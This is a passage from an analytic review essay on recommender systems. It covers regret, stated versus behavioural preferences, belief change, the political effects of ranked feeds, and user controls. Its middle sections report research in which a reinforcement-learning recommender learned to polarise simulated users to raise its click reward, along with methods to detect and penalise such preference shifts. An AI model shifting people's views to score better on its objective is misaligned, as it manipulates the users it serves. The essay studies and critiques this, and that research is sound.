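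*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern. For a week, 21 people, mostly undergraduates, answered short surveys after closing a social media app, covering 1,445 sessions. Regret had a correlation of 0.48 with the feeling of having stayed longer than intended, but only 0.20 with session length. When the analysis included both, the estimated effect of length fell by half, while that of feeling they had stayed too long barely changed. This fits the model, but the survey method may have inflated the stronger correlation. People reported their regret and whether they had stayed longer than intended in the same survey, and someone who regrets a session may decide afterwards that she never meant to stay so long.

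Minimising regretted time would be a poor goal even if we could measure it perfectly. A person who never opens the app has no regretted time, and in the mixed case above, Marta is best off watching one more video than she wanted.

The model also predicts that breaks can help users when videos are moreish. Suppose that one item in ten is a reminder to take a break, which hooks nobody, is worth nothing and never satisfies the wish for a video. Averaged over the feed, this changes p from 0.8 to 0.72, v from 2 to 1.8 and q from 0.8 to 0.82. Marta's utility rises from 1 to about 1.9, and her session shortens from 9 items to 8.1, including breaks. If the videos weren't moreish, the same breaks would waste her time and lower her utility from 5 to 4.4. A platform could therefore learn something about how moreish its videos are from who leaves at a break. Autoplay could provide similar evidence. If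 switching it on lengthens the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 84 people watched short videos that were periodically interrupted by their live camera image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. The cues about the self helped people stop voluntarily. The model predicts this for moreish videos, although stopping sooner doesn't prove that people were better off.

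Another experiment on interruptions fits the model poorly. Ahmed and colleagues cite a field study of One Sec, a tool that makes people wait briefly when they open an app and lets them cancel. Over six weeks, 280 users opened the apps 57% less often. In the model, the reflective self always decides whether to start a session, so a short wait should make little difference. Many people evidently also open the app on impulse, so even a visit is weaker evidence of a considered choice than Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

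Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested the first premise in a different way. If hasty choices misrepresent people, an algorithm trained on them should misrepresent people more than one trained on careful choices. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose between films recommended by strangers, whose names signalled whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Participants favoured their own group, especially when rushed. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unrushed choices.

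The researchers then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from scrolling, which people do almost automatically, while People You May Know learns from decisions about whom to befriend. Users in the United States rated how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts they wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of another race lower. Posts by friends of the user's own race from the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by friends of another race from the next quarter up. People You May Know showed no detectable bias. An audit of Hindu and Muslim users in India found the same difference between the two algorithms.

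The two algorithms differ in more than how hastily users made the choices in their training data, so the audits can't isolate the cause the way the laboratory experiment does. Users may also have hidden a real preference for their own group to sound unprejudiced. But they had the same reason to hide it when they rated possible friends, and the algorithm's ranking of those friends matched their ratings.

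The closest thing to a direct test of the two selves is a preregistered experiment by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. From the answers they trained one recommender on actual preferences and another on ideal ones. New participants reacted to 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. For 2,504 people the two recommenders disagreed, and the results for them were as follows (all but the first row on a seven-point scale):

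| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The group with ideal recommendations was also willing to pay 19% more a month. A feed tuned to clicks would have picked the article that left people feeling less well off, much as the model predicts. However, both recommenders learned from what people said they wanted, so the experiment compared two kinds of stated preference and didn't train a recommender on an ordinary interaction log. It also covered only one article per person, and participants said whether they would return but weren't tracked to see if they did. Anwar and colleagues cite an audit of Twitter that found a similar gap for political tweets in a real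 feed.

### What the model leaves out

Each item in the model is drawn independently from the same pool, so the tenth video is as likely to keep Marta watching as the first. A real feed adapts within minutes, and after she finishes one video of a quarrel, it may well offer another. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out this adaptation for simplicity.

They also hold tastes fixed, so Marta's p and v are the same on her first night with the app and her hundredth. In economists' models of addiction, past consumption changes how much a person gets from the next dose and how bad it feels to go without. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) provides some evidence against fixed tastes. It analysed about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers on a short-video app and found an addiction-like pattern of viewing, which was stronger and lasted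 longer than in a feed that mixed videos with text. But this evidence comes from logs, where a growing habit is hard to distinguish from a growing interest.

The model's most important assumption is the philosophical one that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones and the impulsive self is an obstacle to them. Yet people in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment enjoyed the tempting article more, and it isn't obvious that we should ignore this enjoyment. A person's reflective self can be too strict, or can have absorbed other people's ideas about how to spend an evening. *The Inversion Problem* (2023), a later paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two colleagues, concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". It also points out that automatic choices are often good ones. In situations where people have had plenty of practice,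 a quick response can be better than a deliberate one.

Ahmed and colleagues prefer an account of self-control without two selves, in which the mind makes a single calculation at each moment, weighing the expected reward, the effort and the value of the alternatives. People choose social media because the reward is high and the effort close to nothing. If this account is right, behaviour could still mislead about what people want, because a choice made while scrolling could be one the person regrets an hour later.

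### Functional misalignment

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, treats the conflict between impulse and reflection as part of a broader problem called functional misalignment. This is a structural mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises for and what people want, need or value. It is "functional" because the system is working as its designers built it to.

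Lerman describes three mechanisms. First, fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a model trained for accuracy learns mostly from them. Second, the ranking shapes what people do, and what they do becomes the data for the next ranking, so small early differences grow. Third, across millions of users these loops produce effects that no individual chose, such as hostility between political groups.

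In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the platform drifts towards moreish content because it lengthens sessions. In Lerman's account, the first mechanism pushes the platform the same way even before anyone decides what to maximise, because impulsive behaviour is the part of the log that a model can predict best. The second mechanism adds changing tastes, which Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out.

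Lerman's evidence for feedback loops includes MusicLab, an experiment published in 2006. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs received most of the downloads, the winners varied between identical runs, and a song's quality poorly predicted its success. This is good evidence that rankings can reinforce themselves. It provides little evidence about impulse, because the ranking was not personalised and participants had no temptation to resist. The broader claim, that political polarisation and the poor mental health of teenagers share this origin, remains a hypothesis. Lerman reports no new experiment and acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems.

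On this account, more data and better predictions are the wrong remedies. A model that predicted perfectly what would keep Marta watching would only bring her to p = 5/6 sooner. Lerman thinks transparency is not enough either, because people who know how a feed works still react to it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan agree that more data alone won't help, but they see more use in the data that platforms already have. They call inferring wants from clicks an "inversion problem" and compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn echo times into distances only because physics describes how sound travels through water. Likewise, an engineer needs a psychological theory of how wants lead to clicks before inferring wants from them.

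A theory of when behaviour misleads about what people want could start from the difference between quick actions, such as clicks, and more deliberate ones, such as comments. If a kind of post gets many clicks but few deliberate responses, it is probably tempting people more than it pleases them. But even the slowest action in the log may be partly automatic, so engineers would have to extrapolate beyond the data to estimate what people would do with no haste at all. Nobody yet has a theory precise enough to guide that extrapolation.

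### The defence of behavioural data

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender has asked how to measure whether such a system is aligned with its users' interests. The engineer argued that people would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to random ones, so the systems are already aligned in that basic sense. Without a finer measure, nobody can tell whether a change makes them better aligned.

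Some evidence supports the engineer's side. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, both recommenders beat a random choice of article on every outcome, including whether people felt better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings produced substantial though uneven gains for consumers compared with a list of bestsellers. But economists usually estimate such gains from what people choose, so this result partly assumes the point in dispute, that choices show what people want.

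Comparison with random recommendations is also a less certain test than it looks, because it assumes that the available content would be the same under either method. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can spend effort on quality or on tricks that attract engagement. In its simplest case, where all users are alike and even a plain item has some value to them, engagement ranking rewards tricks until the content is worth nothing to users. Users would be better off with random recommendations, which give creators no reason to use tricks. With two types of user, either method can leave users better off.

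The engineer's other points are harder to answer. Only a small fraction of Netflix's users ever rate anything, and most ignore the controls for customising what they see. Surveys are expensive, and people may answer them to please whoever is asking, whereas logging behaviour takes no effort from users. The engineer also asks whether, if Netflix followed stated preferences and more people cancelled as a result, it should conclude that they truly preferred not to subscribe.

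Anwar and colleagues' model suggests that the answer depends on what people would do instead. In their model, a user weighs how enriching an option is against how tempting it is, and typically gives temptation more weight. Suppose she counts enrichment at a quarter and temptation at three quarters, and her alternative to the streaming service is online gambling:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
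|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, a user who is tempted to gamble will leave to do so and get no benefit. The cat videos at least keep her from gambling, and the popular science show is best for her as long as the cat videos aren't next to it. In simulations where the alternatives were worse than the platform, ranking by clicks benefited users more than ranking purely by enrichment. But for a student who should be revising for an exam, the cat videos do harm, and the documentary might send her back to her books. Cancelling the subscription might therefore help the student, though it would hurt the gambler.

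The engineer's best argument is that Netflix earns its income from subscriptions, not hours of viewing, so if people pay for what they want, the company gains by giving it to them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this, because in it the reflective self decides whether to come. They recommend tracking how many people come as well as how long they stay, and return visits may well be better evidence of utility than anything that happens during a session. But in the model Marta comes whenever her expected utility is above zero. At p = 0.8 she still opens the app, for a utility of 1, although equally good videos with no hook would give her 5. Her subscription would show only that she expects to be better off with the service than without it. That expectation could also be mistaken, since her ability to judge in advance what a visit will be worth to her is only the model's assumption.

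## What users believe, and how recommendations change it

Marta decides whether to open the app and which film to watch based on what she expects, and she may be wrong. The log doesn't record these expectations or her beliefs about the world, such as her doubt about magnesium, although recommendations can change both.

### What a recommendation adds to a choice

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, model a user who has tried a few items and has to guess about the rest. She picks the item with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A recommendation gives her information, which may change her beliefs and therefore her choice. Its value is the utility she gets with it minus the utility she would have got without it. An accurate recommendation therefore has no value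 to her if she would have chosen the same item anyway.

Suppose Marta knows of three films. Film Z is worth 8 out of 10 to her and film W is worth 4, and her beliefs about both are correct. Film X is worth 9, but she believes it is worth 5, perhaps because the poster looks dull. Without a recommendation, she watches Z.

| The system shows her | She watches | The log shows | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
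| Film Z | Z | success | 0 |
| Film X, with no reason to change her mind | Z | failure | 0 |
| Film X, with credible information about it | X | success | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Film W, with a trailer that makes it look like a 9 | W | success | 4 − 8 = −4 |

A system trained on clicks recommends Z, because people with Marta's beliefs click on Z. The system logs a success, but the recommendation adds nothing to her welfare. Credible information about X would raise her welfare by 1, while the misleading trailer lowers it by 4, but both produce the same log entry.

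Whether she switches from Z to X depends on how much she trusts the recommendation. If it moves her belief about X a fraction k of the way from 5 to 9, she switches only when 5 + 4k is more than the 8 she expects from Z, so k has to exceed 0.75. If her belief moves only halfway, she expects a 7 from X and still picks Z. The log then records that she ignored X, and a model trained on many such records will stop offering people the film they would like best.

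A recommendation can also help by making someone more certain. The film example treats utility as equal to a film's value. For a user who dislikes risk, the 2019 model makes utility rise more slowly as value grows, so an uncertain item has a lower expected utility than a certain one with the same average value. Choosing by expected utility then means choosing the item with the highest

μ − ½γσ²

where μ is the value she expects, σ² is the variance of her belief about that value and γ measures how much she dislikes risk. If Marta expects 8.5 from film X with a variance of 4, and γ is 0.5, the film counts as only 7.5. She will choose Z, which she is sure about, until something reduces her doubt.

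The model could also explain why people's viewing narrows over time. Suppose Marta expects a value of 0 from every film, with a variance of 1, and then watches one that gives her 0.5. With the correlation between similar films that Aridor and colleagues use in their example, she now expects 0.25 from a similar film, with a variance of 0.75, and 0.125 from a more distant one, with a variance of 0.94. She picks the similar film next, and her log begins to look like that of someone with narrow tastes, though she may just not know what else she would enjoy. In their simulations, viewing narrowed in this way without any recommender. Recommendations made each user's choices more varied, but also made different users' choices more alike.

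### Asking people about films they have not seen

Interaction logs don't record what people believed before they chose, so researchers have to ask them. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) did this in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, using MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender from a research lab at the University of Minnesota. Members find films on MovieLens, watch them elsewhere and come back later to rate them.

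From March 2023 to May 2024, the researchers showed members eight films in the second row of the homepage and asked whether they had seen them. For each film they had not seen, members could enter the rating they expected to give it, from half a star to five stars, and how sure they were, from one to five. Three of the films came at random from a pool the researchers renewed every month, four came from the hundred the recommender ranked highest for that member, and one was a recent release.

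The site made about three million requests, and less than 1% of them produced a belief. It received 28,457 beliefs about 7,518 films from 3,199 members, while another 19,182 members never answered. By contrast, the Kuaishou users in the sample described earlier each added about 130 lines a day to the log without answering any questions.

The answers were sensible. Members were surer about popular films and more likely to watch a film if they expected to like it and felt certain about it. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), which uses these data, reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. This is a good reason to collect beliefs, but the comparison can include only films that people later watched and rated. It would leave out Marta's mistake about film X, because she expected a 5 and didn't watch it.

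The dataset is weakest on how recommendations change beliefs, since only about 9.5% of the average member's recorded beliefs concerned a film that the site also recommended to them. A field experiment from 2021 provides better evidence. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, took the 750 films that MovieLens would have ranked highest for each of 1,006 members. They went down each list three films at a time and assigned the three at random. One became a control. The second could appear in a survey about the member's expectations, which brought it to her attention without recommending it. The third could appear both in the survey and among the site's "top picks". Over six months, members watched the following shares of the films in the threes that the survey or the top picks actually reached:

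| Group | Watched, judging by ratings | Watched, by a stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Survey and recommendation | 3.6% | 3.2% |

The stricter measure requires evidence that the member watched the film during the study. By that measure, drawing attention to a film had little effect, while recommending it more than doubled the chance of her watching it. However, the top picks stayed on the homepage, so some of this difference may come from seeing the film repeatedly rather than from learning anything about it.

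Recommendations had a much smaller effect on beliefs. On average, they neither made members more certain nor brought their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. They did both when a member had been very unsure, but even at the highest level of uncertainty, the expected rating moved only about 0.055 of a star towards the prediction, which would seldom change a choice. The test probably understates the effect, because a member convinced by the recommendation would watch the film and drop out of the comparison. Recommendations also raised the chance that a member opened the film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, and beliefs moved further among those who did. A new version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), concludes that information has a stronger influence than attention, particularly on less experienced consumers.

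All of this assumes that a film's worth to the viewer is fixed, so her rating afterwards can show whether she was right. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) casts some doubt on that. In this laboratory study, participants saw a cue showing whether a music recommender predicted they would like or dislike a song, then heard the song and rated it. The cues changed the ratings, and a "dislike" cue lowered them more when people trusted the system more. A trusted recommender may therefore change the ratings that researchers use to check its predictions.

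### Three viewers of one false claim

Beliefs about the world raise a different problem, because a feed can change them without affecting what users choose on the platform. Suppose that Ines, who checks health claims for a newspaper, watches the magnesium video and leaves the same labels as Marta and Viktor. Afterwards, Viktor is more confident in a false claim, Marta is undecided, and Ines has material for an article.

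Suppose a second video explains what clinical trials have found about magnesium. If the model predicts the same actions for both videos, the weighted sum gives them the same score, even if one misinforms most of its viewers and the other leaves them better informed. If the false video has a slightly higher chance of a long view, it ranks first. The beliefs viewers form can affect the score only through what they do next, and in most feeds only the next few actions count.

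An objective of this kind would rank the trial video higher if people watched it for longer, so it has no built-in preference for falsehood. But false claims may prompt more of the actions it gives weight to. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a feedback loop between what users do and what the ranking makes visible. In the model, extra weight on likes or reshares amplifies misinformation.

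Platforms can add terms for source quality to their ranking formulas. These seem to help, since chronological feeds, as noted earlier, gave untrustworthy sources more views. But these terms measure the quality of the publisher, not what Viktor now believes. To include his beliefs, a platform would have to ask viewers, few of whom would answer, and someone would have to decide which answers were true.

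### How a system can gain by changing its users

The harm described so far is a side effect, but a system that optimises over a long period could also score better on its objective by changing its users. Such systems usually use reinforcement learning, which trains a program to maximise its total reward over a series of steps. If the reward is clicks, the program can get more of them by finding what a user already likes, or by shifting her tastes or beliefs towards something that is plentiful or easy to predict.

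Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the second route user tampering. They use a variable, θ, for whatever affects a user's clicks but is missing from the log, such as her opinions. Recommendations influence θ, which influences later clicks, which determine the reward. Tampering is "learnable" if the system could increase its expected reward by changing θ. The system "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on θ. Neither definition requires the system to have a concept of manipulation.

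Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested this in a simulation. A program recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. They added a rule that posts from the opposing side make a user more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a maximum chance of 0.75.

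Under this rule, a program can get more clicks by showing this user right-wing posts first. Recommending only left-wing posts gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to push her to the limit. Showing those eight and then 22 left-wing posts gets 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. The total stays above 12 as long as she reaches the limit within 16 right-wing posts. A program that considered only the next click would never start this sequence, because she is a quarter as likely to click the first right-wing post as a left-wing one.

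The trained program learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their leanings, then recommended mostly right-wing posts until about halfway through, and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, since doing so would have gained nothing under the rule. The same phases appeared with simulated users who were not part of its training.

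This shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will use such an opportunity if one exists. It isn't evidence that one exists on a real platform, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, as a simplified version of a finding about social media users. Tampering was also unnecessary for a high reward, since a crude program that recommended at random for the first third of the session, and then stuck to the source with the best record, earned about as much. The paper also uses "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, although only the chance of a click changes in the simulation. A real person could click on more left-wing posts without changing her mind about anything.

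### Measuring a shift in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to detect such changes before a company releases a new system. They represent a user's tastes at each moment by a vector u and an item by a vector x, and model engagement as the dot product u·x. Ordinary metrics add up this engagement over time, using the user's tastes at each moment. A system could therefore replace her tastes completely and still score well, provided she stayed engaged.

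Their remedy is to evaluate the same items by other tastes as well:

shift = Σ E[ u·x − u_safe·x ]

Here u is what the user likes under the new system, and u_safe is what she would like under conditions that the designers consider safe. Suppose a feed raises Marta's taste for quarrel videos from 0.2 to 0.9. If u_safe is her initial tastes, a quarrel video contributes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to the shift. For u_safe, Carroll and colleagues use both the user's initial tastes and the tastes she would develop with random recommendations. They call the changes under random recommendations "natural preference shifts".

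To estimate these quantities, they train a model on past logs to infer a user's tastes from her choices, then simulate how those tastes would change under the new recommender. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. The table compares programs that maximise immediate engagement with programs that use reinforcement learning (RL), with and without a penalty for shifting tastes. Each figure is the total value of the items users chose.

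| Judged by | Immediate | RL | Immediate, with penalty | RL, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted program. But judged by users' original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted program also shifted tastes, though less, so avoiding long-term optimisation is only a partial remedy. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced the reinforcement learner's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would accept it.

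The programs ranked in the same order when the researchers replaced the true tastes with estimates from the logs. This is encouraging, but the simulated users tended to adopt whatever tastes were convenient, and the researchers made people more predictable in some regions of taste so that the incentive to shift them would be visible. The method also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, the psychological theory that Kleinberg and Mullainathan found missing. In the tests, the model still worked when this assumption was moderately wrong. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate preferences in practice.

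Choosing the baseline is partly an ethical decision. A user's initial tastes are a poor standard over several years, since people grow up, move house and develop new interests. Random recommendations avoid the influence of a ranking, but few people would consider a random stream of videos a natural environment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on both the total change in preferences relative to a baseline and the change at each step. The proposal allows for the fact that preferences normally change and that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

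Real users may also resist changes to their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less recommended content when their opinions drift, and whose opinions then return towards a baseline. Simulations with passive users would exaggerate how much recommendations change such people's opinions, although people can only react to drift they notice.

### Political attitudes on real platforms

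The best-known field evidence seems to contradict these worries. In Guess and colleagues' 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their time on the platforms. But after three months, it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

This is strong evidence that replacing the ranking would not quickly change people's politics. It is weaker evidence that the ranking had never influenced them, because most of these users had already spent years with it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested switching in both directions. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Before the study, 76%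 had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with staying on the same feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
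| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift but notable for seven weeks. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change in either direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Their chronological feeds would then contain more conservative posts too, so switching the algorithm off later would not restore their earlier feeds. If Facebook works in a similar way, the 2020 experiments would have found no effect even if the ranking had once changed people's views.

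However, the two groups on X had chosen their feeds before the study and may have differed in ways the survey did not measure. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but someone who seeks out a chronological feed might react more strongly to losing it. The results also come from one platform in one summer.

The X experiment shows that a ranking can change opinions, but it does not show tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it. Tampering would require the system to recommend different items because of how they affect users' later clicks. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to individual posts, so the conservative shift could be a by-product. But if a company keeps the changes that raise retention over several months, and some of them work by altering what people want, it will select for that alteration without anyone intending it.

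The 2020 comparison has another weakness. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the published analysis did not account for these changes. For part of the study, then, the chronological feed was compared with a version of the algorithm that did more than usual to limit such claims.

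### What people produce for a ranked feed

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, that people who post learn which ones spread, and that the supply of content gradually changes for everyone. Even a perfect experiment on individuals would miss this possible effect.

An experiment that switches a small group of users to a chronological feed cannot detect this, because both groups see posts by authors who are writing for the ranked feed that nearly everyone else still uses. Suppose a person's attitude is the sum of an effect of her own feed, f, and an effect of what authors have learned to produce, s. The average attitude is f₁ + s in one group and f₀ + s in the other, so the difference is f₁ − f₀, however large s is.

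Marta may have contributed to s herself, since her sceptical viewing of the magnesium video counted in the video's favour like any other viewing. A speaker who notices that his boldest claims hold people's attention longest has a good reason to make another such video, which Viktor may then see.

Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The mechanism is plausible, and the model of clickbait described earlier shows how it could make content worse for everyone. But the argument could be used to explain away any null result, so it needs to be tested separately. Researchers could switch whole communities to another ranking and record what their members post, or follow the same authors before and after a platform changes its weights. X changed several of its published weights between August and December 2026, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible,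 although many other things that affect what people post also changed in those months.

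## What happens to the opinions users state

A week before her midnight session, Marta said in a survey that she wanted fewer videos of people fighting. During the session, she pressed "hate" on a video of a fight over a television. Whether either statement changes her feed depends on how the app collected it and what the ranking system did with it.

### How platforms ask

Platforms ask users about single items and about the whole service. The question wordings below come from Cunningham and colleagues and from two papers by company staff. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes TikTok's surveys, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's.

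| Level | Platform | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Facebook, Instagram | "Is this post worth your time?" | A scale or yes/no |
| Item | Kuaishou | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Satisfied, dissatisfied, uncertain |
| Item | TikTok | Whether the user liked a recent video | "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it", "I don't like it" |
| User | YouTube | "Which of the following have you experienced on your YouTube homepage today?" | A list of complaints |
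| User | Facebook, Instagram | What the user came across in the past seven days | Bullying, nudity, misinformation and so on |

YouTube's list lets users report too many spoilers, too much clickbait, too many celebrities or too few new topics. Marta's complaint would fit badly, so she would have to tick "Other problem". Even if the question were better, her answer might not affect her own feed, because platforms mostly use user-level answers to judge the product. Two platforms told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that they used satisfaction surveys to evaluate new features or long-term progress. Marta's answer would be counted with everyone else's, and even the combined result may be of limited use. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

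An item-level answer gets further, because it can become a training example. At TikTok, "I don't like it" becomes a one and the other two answers both become zeros, so this part of the model can't distinguish enjoyment from indifference. The model learns to predict the answer for videos nobody asked about, and the prediction enters the ranking objective as one more term:

final score = Σ weight × P(survey answer) + scores for likes, follows and so on

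Employees also choose these weights. A strong enough prediction that the user will keep watching can still outweigh an opinion that reaches this stage.

### One answer in 10,000 views

Recommender systems collect few stated opinions. Questionnaires interrupt people, so Kuaishou shows them on only about 0.5% of video views. Users respond to fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

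Users in the Kuaishou log described earlier average 130 views a day. At that rate, a user would see a questionnaire about twice every three days and answer at most one every eleven weeks. In that time, her log would gain 10,000 play times and 80,000 yes-or-no labels.

Kuaishou asks its question only after the user has watched seven seconds or half the video, so that people judge something they have seen. This timing excludes some of the most useful cases. Of her ten videos, Marta would not be asked about the knife video, from which she learned what she wanted in three seconds, or the fight, which she left after six.

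The few answers then have to compete with behaviour during training. A simple way to learn from both is to add up their errors:

loss = Σ errors on behaviour + λ Σ errors on survey answers

Suppose a model has a single number, p, for how well quarrel videos suit people like Marta, and uses it to predict both long views and satisfaction. Out of 10,000 views, 8,000 were long, and the one survey answer was "dissatisfied". With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the best value of p is the weighted average of all the labels:

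p = 8,000 / (10,000 + λ)

When λ = 1, the answer lowers p from 0.8 to 0.7999. Raising λ to 10,000 lowers p to 0.4, but then one accidental answer counts as much as 10,000 views.

Real models give satisfaction its own output, so they can predict that Marta will watch a quarrel to the end and be dissatisfied with it. But if the outputs share embeddings and lower layers, behaviour almost entirely determines what those shared parts represent. They may then leave out whatever distinguishes satisfied from dissatisfied viewers, unless it also helps to predict clicks. Li and colleagues report that survey answers often get too little weight in the gradient, the set of corrections made at each training step, to change the model much. They therefore gave the answers their own parameters.

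### Why so few people use the controls

Marta can use a platform's user controls at any time, without waiting for a questionnaire. *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, found nine common types of control on the five platforms most popular with teenagers. Yet most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users used any control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

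Low use of a control isn't enough to show that most people are content with what they get, though perhaps they are. Use can also depend heavily on the default. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021, taken from a lawsuit by Massachusetts, about the option to hide like counts, which doesn't affect ranking. When users had to opt in, 0.72% hid the counts. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden.

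Neither figure measures how many people prefer hidden counts. The other 65% in the second case changed the setting, so most people will use a control if they care enough and can find it. If the two groups were alike and the setting was equally easy to find, about 34% of users would have kept whichever version they were given, so we can't infer their preference from the fact that they left the setting alone.

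Many people also don't know what controls they have. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know that its "Not interested" button existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. That is compatible with the low figures from the workshop, since someone who pressed the button only once counts as having used it.

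The design of feedback controls affects how often people use them, even when people know the controls exist. Mozilla gave volunteers a browser extension that added a one-click "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, whose own controls took at least two clicks. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, people with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those without it. This difference was not statistically significant because individuals varied so much. It became significant, at 50 against 23, when Mozilla excluded anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. Excluding people based on the outcome being measured can bias the result, but the ratio hardly changed. One platform at the workshop reported a larger effect, with participation rising as much as tenfold after it made controls easier to find or prompted people to use them.

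People may also have tried the buttons and given up. One participant in Mozilla's *Does this button work?* said, "The algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long." But Mozilla's respondents had volunteered for a project about unwanted recommendations, so they were probably more frustrated than most. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, people who had used "Not interested" on unwanted videos rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, so they do not seem to have thought it useless. There is better evidence that poor design keeps use low than that people have given up, though they would have good reason to give up if the buttons did nothing.

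### Whether the buttons work

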